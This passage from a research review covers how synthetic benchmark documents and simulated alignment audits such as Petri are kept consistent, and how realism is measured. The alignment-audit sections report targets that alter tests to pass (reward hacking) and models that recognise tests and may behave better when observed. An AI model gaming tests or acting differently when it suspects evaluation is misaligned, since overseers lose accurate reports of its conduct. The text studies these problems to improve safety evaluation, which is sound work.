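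These layers prevent contradictions in the log better than in the documents. For example, a model might write a review praising a colleague's code but enter "changes requested" in the verdict field. The program acts on the field, so later documents will mention the requested changes. The log is consistent, but someone reading only the documents sees an approving review followed by a demand for changes.

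The models also influence the facts more than the design suggests. Flynt states that no field in the log comes from model output, but a model decides whether a piece of code is complete, whether a review approves it, and sometimes how far a sale has progressed. These decisions needn't cause contradictions, since the program records them and gives them to later writers, but it also records poor decisions as fact.

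### The evaluation on ten incidents

Flynt compared OrgForge with two simpler methods on ten incidents. In the "chained" method, a model writes five documents in sequence from a short brief and is given all the earlier documents each time. In the "parallel" method, it writes each document from the brief alone.

The main measure, which he calls fidelity, is a weighted average of three scores:

fidelity = 0.35 s_ent + 0.45 s_nli + 0.20 s_num

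Here s_ent is the share of recorded names and identifiers that the text mentions, s_nli is an NLI model's score for how well the text supports the recorded facts, and s_num is how well the numbers agree. A separate score measures whether the documents mention the same people, components and ticket numbers.

| Method | Documents per incident | Agreement on names and identifiers | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
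| OrgForge | 19.5 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Chained | 5 | 0.850 | 0.540 |
| Parallel | 5 | 0.647 | 0.532 |

OrgForge's fidelity is 0.46 higher than the chained method's. Chaining made the documents agree with one another more often but hardly changed how well they matched the brief. Flynt attributes this to the model inventing a fact in an early document, such as the cause of an outage, and copying it into the later ones.

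If this is right, it affects filtering as well as generation. A detector that compares the documents only with one another will pass five that repeat the same invented cause, even though they contradict an answer key taken from the brief.

However, Flynt doesn't report how many facts were invented, and the fidelity measure gives similar penalties for leaving a fact out and for getting it wrong. A document that mentioned none of the recorded names but was otherwise accurate would score 0.65. Much of the 0.46 gain could therefore come from fuller coverage of the facts rather than fewer contradictions.

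The comparison is also uneven. Flynt scored OrgForge's documents against its event log, but the simpler methods' documents against the brief. For OrgForge, he measured agreement on names as the share of mentions that match the log, but for the simpler methods he measured it as the overlap between pairs of documents. Two sound documents that mention different people have little overlap, so this measure puts the simpler methods at a disadvantage.

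The number check is also lenient, since it accepts any value within 15% of the recorded one. If an outage is recorded as 62.3 hours, a document that lists it as 55 hours and another that lists it as 70 would both pass.

Flynt designed OrgForge, chose the measures and ran the evaluation alone. The gap of 0.46 is large enough that OrgForge probably has some advantage over the simpler methods, but the size of that advantage is uncertain. A better test would have all three methods write the same documents from the same facts, score them against the same record, and have people count the contradictions.

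### Templates instead of a language model

Roig's RIKER writes its documents from templates, without a language model. A program first creates shared pools of people, companies and properties, then draws from these to fill a database with facts. The templates turn the database into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. If an agent closes a lease, the same agent's name appears in the related sales report. The templates vary in tone, section order and standard wording.

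The program produces the answer keys by querying the database. To find how many leases were active in the third quarter of 2024, for example, it counts the matching records. It can also generate questions about people who don't exist, using names from the pool that it left out of the documents. The correct answer is that the documents don't contain the information. If a model wrote the prose, there would be a small risk that it had invented someone with that name.

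RIKER can still produce contradictions if its program has a fault. For example, a lease could end before it begins if nobody wrote a rule against it, and a mistake in a template appears in every document that uses it. But such errors follow a pattern, so a builder who finds one can correct them all at once, whereas a language model's errors usually need separate repairs.

The main drawback is a lack of realism, which Roig acknowledges as a "reality gap". He argues that a system that can't find facts in RIKER's documents will also fail on real ones, which is plausible but untested. He doesn't claim that a good score predicts success with real documents.

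Templates may also make facts easier to find, since each kind of fact appears in a limited number of forms. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model answered 94.7% of the questions correctly, and the same model reached about 97% in a follow-up study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026). But with 200,000 tokens, the best score in the original study was 77.6%, and no model got more than about 60% of the questions that combine documents. So RIKER is not an easy test overall, but much of its difficulty comes from volume and counting rather than language. Measuring the effect of the templates would require natural documents with the same facts, which neither study has.

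Templates do little harm when the real text is also repetitive, as computer logs are. *SLS-Bench* (2026) tests how well models summarize such logs. GPT-5.2 turns a report of a real incident into a structured description and then creates simulators that produce the log lines. The same model also checks the results, so it may repeat its own misreadings.

### Facts that nobody modelled

A simulation can keep facts consistent only if someone has built them into it. In OrgForge, every incident is a failure of the company's technical infrastructure, and each customer has a single contact person. If a model gives an employee different previous jobs in two chats, there is no record of which is right.

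This does no harm if the questions cover only what is in the record, as Flynt recommends. But that rules out questions about many of the things that make long texts hard to follow, such as promises, moods and half-remembered conversations.

Rules about the world have the same limit. The fairy-tale dragon who chases the prince during his year-long sleep could not do so in a simulation that recorded whether he was asleep and required him to be awake before he moved. Someone would have to think of that rule in advance. Arya (2026), in *RECON*, uses such rules to build criminal, medical and financial case files. Each rule p has a set of required facts Rₚ and a set of facts Eₚ that it establishes. It can apply only when all the required facts are already in the current state Sₜ:

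If Rₚ ⊆ Sₜ, then Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ Eₚ

One rule is that an investigator can't act on evidence before someone has found it. Another is that no effect can have an earlier date and time than its cause. All 1,604 of the benchmark's questions passed the checks on structure and time, but these checks apply to the plan behind each case, which a model still has to turn into prose.

### Comparing the text with the record

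The record makes the finished text much easier to check. Statements that are all true of one possible situation can't contradict one another, so a checker with a consistent record only needs to compare each sentence with the record. For a passage of 40 sentences, that takes 40 comparisons instead of the 780 needed to check every pair. The checker would also find the error about Ana without combining three statements, because the wrong date would differ from the recorded one.

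False alarms are still a problem, but a smaller one than when the checker compares every pair of sentences. If it wrongly flags 1% of sound sentences and its errors are independent, it flags 33% of sound 40-sentence passages. At the same error rate per pair, checking every pair would flag almost all of them.

In *Context Is Not Comprehension*, Pan and Williams (2025) use such checks in Verbose ListOps, a benchmark that hides arithmetic inside stories of about 10,000 tokens. A program creates a nested formula, such as MAX(SUM(2, 1), 4), and computes the answer, here 4. A model then writes a scene for each operation. In their example, an engineer receives one crate of parts in the morning and two more later, and calls the total her "Daily Cell Intake". A later scene compares this total with four and keeps the larger number. The story never states the intermediate result, so the reader must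 work it out.

A model compares each scene with a list of rules and requests revisions, up to six times. A script then counts the numbers in the scene. Every input must appear exactly as often as the formula requires, and no other numbers may appear, with minor exceptions. The filler between scenes must contain almost no numbers. If a scene keeps failing, the system abandons the whole story. Finally, a stronger model, given the formula, checks the complete story step by step, and the builders discard stories that fail.

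The script's ban on unlisted numbers is especially useful because it catches additions as well as changes. For example, a model might add to the Ana passage that she left the company at the end of 2023, before her promotion in March 2024. If her departure isn't in the record, checking only the recorded facts will miss the error, but rejecting every unlisted date will catch it. The ban makes the stories plainer, but a builder could relax it for details that are unlikely to affect the answer.

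A script that counts numbers can't check whether the story uses them correctly. If the engineer kept the smaller quantity instead of the larger, all the numbers would still be right. Only the model checks can catch this error. They have the same weaknesses as other model judges, although it helps that they are given the intended operation.

Pan and Williams don't report how many stories they discarded or how many faults remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every formula when it appeared without a story, but only 55.3% of the stories. Pan and Williams attribute the difference to the distracting narrative, which is probably the main reason. But they don't report having people solve the stories, so faulty text could have caused some of the failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro also made the final check, and a related model wrote the stories, which may have given Gemini 2.5 Pro an advantage over its competitors.

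The stories cost about $1,500 for 1,000 items, or $1.50 each. That is around five times what Islam and colleagues paid in model fees per question, but the stories are far longer.

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) applies similar checks to company records. A program checks that the numbers in a document match their source, that the people and facts it refers to exist, and that events follow the planned order. If a document fails, the model gets the list of errors and tries again, up to a fixed limit. Some plans include a deliberate mistake that an employee later corrects. For these, the program also checks that the wrong value matches the plan and that the mistake, its discovery and its correction appear in that order. A general contradiction detector would flag such a document, but a program with access to the plan can distinguish an intended conflict from an accidental one.

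Checking only names and times misses other errors. In Arya's case files, a program compares the times, people and evidence numbers in the prose with the plan, and the model rewrites passages that don't match. A passage could pass this check and still misreport what a witness said. When three people independently answered each of 200 questions, their majority answer matched the key for about 86% of them. They judged the prose faithful for 90% and flagged about 13% as ambiguous.

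Some of the mismatches were probably the readers' mistakes. The case files are 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long, and even models that received the structured record instead of the prose answered fewer than 55% of the questions correctly. To separate reader mistakes from errors in the text, a builder could show people each disputed passage beside its entry in the record and ask whether the two agree.

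## Contradictions in simulated scenarios for alignment testing

Test builders can fix the facts in advance only if they can plan the whole test in advance. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance when it has a chance to deceive a user or sabotage a task. In many of these tests, the tested model can take actions, and another language model often makes up the consequences as the test goes along.

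### How an automated audit works

Petri is an open-source tool for running such tests. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each audit involves three models: an auditor, the target being tested, and a judge. The auditor gets a short instruction, such as to find out whether a coding assistant will cheat when it can't pass a test. It writes the target's standing instructions, defines the tools the target can use, and plays the user. The files the target asks to open don't exist, so the auditor makes up plausible contents for them. The judge reads the finished transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

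Suppose the target is an assistant in a personnel department. It opens Ana's staff file, and the auditor writes that she joined in March 2021. The user says that this is wrong, so the target changes the date to March 2022, and the auditor replies "Record updated". Ten turns later, after the auditor has invented several emails, the target opens the file again, and the auditor writes March 2021. Each result is plausible on its own, but the file now contradicts the update. No database stores the new date, so the file stays consistent only if the auditor takes the date from the earlier conversation.

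Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested how well models handle such updates in *EnvSimBench*. They gave seven models the contents of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the tool's reply and any changes to the contents. A program ran the same code to get the right answer. When the call changed nothing, the models got the contents right at least 99% of the time. When it did change something, they got everything right only 10% to 23% of the time.

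The models often gave the correct reply even when they updated the contents incorrectly. For calls that should have made at least three changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the contents wrong. This kind of error stays hidden until the target reads the contents again.

These figures don't measure how often contradictions occur. Some of the required values were times from the computer's clock, which no model could predict, whereas an auditor can invent any time as long as it keeps to it. The models also answered without extended reasoning. But they were given the current contents, which a Petri auditor has to work out from the conversation.

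### What a contradiction gives away

A contradiction in a benchmark item can unfairly lower a model's score. An audit has no answer key, and the main danger is that a contradiction will let the target detect that the situation isn't real. If the target then behaves better than it would in real use, the audit makes it look safer than it is.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) divides the signs that a scenario is a test into those that come from the task and those that come from the simulated environment. A task may give the target unusual authority or conflicting goals because the test is about how it handles them. Conflicting goals aren't a contradiction in the sense used here, since a real employer can also ask for two incompatible things. Anthropic lists inconsistent tool responses, however, among the environmental signs, which are generally avoidable.

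It is less clear how much suspicion changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This is only a correlation, and an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, but did as it was told.

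Agents also become suspicious without any contradiction. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) planted the employees' messages in a simulated company workspace before each run instead of having a model improvise them. Agents still often voiced the suspicion that they were being tested. Removing every contradiction from an audit is therefore probably not enough to make it convincing.

### Filtering and revising the auditor's turns

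Petri 2.0 added a filter that checks each of the auditor's turns before the target sees it. If a turn seems unrealistic, the filter sends it back to the auditor to rewrite. Anthropic also edited the instructions by hand, often adding background so that the auditor had less to invent. It tested both changes on ten target models. For Claude models, stated awareness of being tested fell by a median of 37.2% with the filter, 21.7% with the new instructions and 47.3% with both.

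Anthropic doesn't report how many inconsistent tool responses the filter caught, so this is evidence about realism as a whole. The changes also made opportunities for misbehaviour appear later and less conspicuously, and some targets seem to have missed them.

A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, so *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a "realism win rate". A model judge compares an audit transcript with one from real use and decides which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the audit, so 50% would mean that the judge can't tell the two apart.

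This measure depends on how the transcripts are presented to the judge. *Measuring eval awareness* reports that audits' win rates were higher when the audit came second in the pair, by 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 7 to 9 with Claude Opus 4.5. When the same judges rated transcripts one at a time, every audit scored below every real transcript. The study used only ten audits, but the effect for Sonnet 4.5 is too large to ignore. Win rates are more useful for comparing methods under the same judge than for deciding whether an audit is realistic enough.

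Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, went beyond filtering by having the auditor revise every turn. The auditor drafts a turn, a second copy of the target model explains how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. A copy of the target then picks the more convincing version. In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts of each turn, revised each one twice, and used the best of the four in the audit. The researchers tried this with 149 instructions.

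| Target | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, revised turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Stated awareness of being tested also fell, although GPT-5.5 had shown very little to begin with. Each target judged its own audits, so the rows aren't comparable. Opus 4.8's audits may have been as realistic as the other targets', but Opus 4.8 may have been better at spotting them.

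Repeatedly revising a draft helped far more than writing more drafts. With Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of revision raised the win rate from 9% to 34% on a smaller set of instructions, while choosing among up to eight unrevised drafts barely changed it. A likely reason is that a critic can point to a particular fault for the auditor to remove, whereas a new draft may have the same fault.

Using the target as the critic makes sense for contradictions too, because a contradiction that the target never detects can't make it suspect that the scenario is a test. A filter for benchmark items, by contrast, should also catch contradictions that the tested models would miss, because these still affect scores. Ahlqvist and colleagues didn't count contradictions before or after revision, so we don't know whether their method removes them.

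Revision might add contradictions, because it gives the auditor more facts to keep consistent. The revised audits contained more detail and ran longer. The share that reached the limit of 30 auditor turns rose from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5.

The revised audits also strayed further from their instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for following the instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73 when GPT-5.5 was the target, and by less for the other targets. The gains in realism remained among instructions that the auditor followed about as well as before, so straying from the instructions doesn't explain the gains.

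### Supplying real code and tools

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code. They ran 50 audits on reward hacking, which here meant altering a test to make it pass when the user had forbidden it. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The target, Sonnet 4.5, didn't cheat significantly more or less often.

This study is one of the few to look at contradictions separately. For one of the instructions, Kissane and colleagues examined the judge's reasons whenever it correctly identified the audit. With real material, the judge was much less likely to call the audit "too clean", but slightly more likely to mention inconsistent tool results. They think the environments had become more complicated and so harder for the auditor to track.

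That is plausible, but nobody checked whether the results were really inconsistent. The judge may also have mentioned them more often because a more obvious sign was gone.

Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the target model inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, which supplied the system prompt and tools. In coding audits, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21% but left stated awareness roughly unchanged. The program makes the tools authentic, but it doesn't supply the facts of an invented scenario.

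Another experiment used ordinary tasks to test how much of the problem came from the environment. Each audit started with the first message of a real coding session, and the judge compared the audit with the rest of that session. No single method reached a win rate of 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Since the task was the same in both transcripts, the judge must have recognized the audit from something else in the simulation. It could have been contradictions, but it could also have been tidy code or an unnatural user.

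Real material can change what an audit measures. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave auditors a real codebase and had three models rate the results. Realism rose clearly only in the two groups of audits where it had been lowest, from 6.8 to 8.3 and from 6.3 to 7.5 on a ten-point scale. In those groups, the reward hacking score fell from 3.9 to 1.8 and from 4.8 to 1.3. If the original audits had been making the targets suspicious, we would expect the targets to cheat more in the realistic ones. The codebase may have made it harder for the auditor to set up a situation that tempted the target to cheat.

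### Continuing a real transcript

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had the auditor take over partway through 100 real, public coding sessions. A model chose a natural place to cut each session, and the auditor continued from there for up to three exchanges. With three target models and three kinds of situation, this made 900 audits.

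In a sample of 90 audits, the win rate was 0.42, almost the same as the 0.43 for the original sessions. Audits that the auditor built from scratch scored 0.29. The target's text raised the possibility of a test in five of the 900 audits, compared with one of the 100 real sessions. One of the five involved an invented version identifier that the target's text described as looking fake, which is a problem of implausibility rather than contradiction.

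The win rates are less impressive than they look, because the judge read the real part of the session along with the continuation. The 90 audits came from only ten sessions, and differences between sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates. A contradiction near the end might barely affect the judge's overall impression. Showing the judge the real opening and asking it to choose between the real and invented continuations would be a harder test.

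A real opening also gives the auditor more facts to contradict. Lim and Neo's auditor didn't have full access to the code the session was about, so it could easily invent a file that conflicted with the project. Such a conflict has little time to surface in three exchanges.

### Looking for the contradictions themselves

*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* comes closest to testing whether more consistent scenarios arouse less suspicion. Models wrote a detailed plan for each of 16 scenarios, covering the files, the tools and the user's character. The auditor then ran each scenario on the target model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, five times with this plan and five times with only a short summary.

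In three of the 80 audits without a plan, the target clearly stated that it was in a test, each time after noticing something odd in the data. In one, it suspected that a "test mock" was intercepting its commands and returning a fake failure. The target never stated that it was in a test in the 80 audits with a plan. But even if the plans made no difference, all three cases would fall in the group without plans about one time in eight.

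The study also reports that plans made the audits much more consistent, but mostly in the sense that the five runs of a scenario resembled one another. Five runs can have the same files and each contain a contradiction. Even with a plan, the auditor wrote the files' contents during the audit. A plan settles many facts in advance, but unlike a record outside the model, it doesn't keep track of changes such as the new date in Ana's file.

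A more direct experiment would add contradictions to consistent sessions. Researchers could change one tool result so that it conflicts with an earlier one, and make an equally large change that creates no conflict in a control group. They could then compare how often the target voices suspicion and how it behaves afterwards. None of these studies did this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### What human ratings can add

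Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, asked people to rate 100 scenarios from a set of 904 alignment tests. Models wrote many of the 904, some of them with Petri. Five people rated each of the 100 scenarios, and the average for "overall realism" was 4.10 out of 5.

That average includes ratings for clarity, importance and how well the scenario tested the intended behaviour. The two ratings closest to realism were lower, at 3.86 for plausibility and 3.91 for naturalness. Petrova and Burden attribute the plausibility score to deliberately hostile tests, such as attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

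People had also reviewed every machine-written scenario and removed unrealistic ones before the set was final, so the ratings are weak evidence of what an auditor produces unsupervised. The participants didn't rate consistency, and a contradiction between two tool results may not make a scenario seem implausible. Even the English students looking for errors in short stories missed about a third of the errors. To find contradictions in audits, raters would need the full transcript and instructions to mark any two results that can't both be true.
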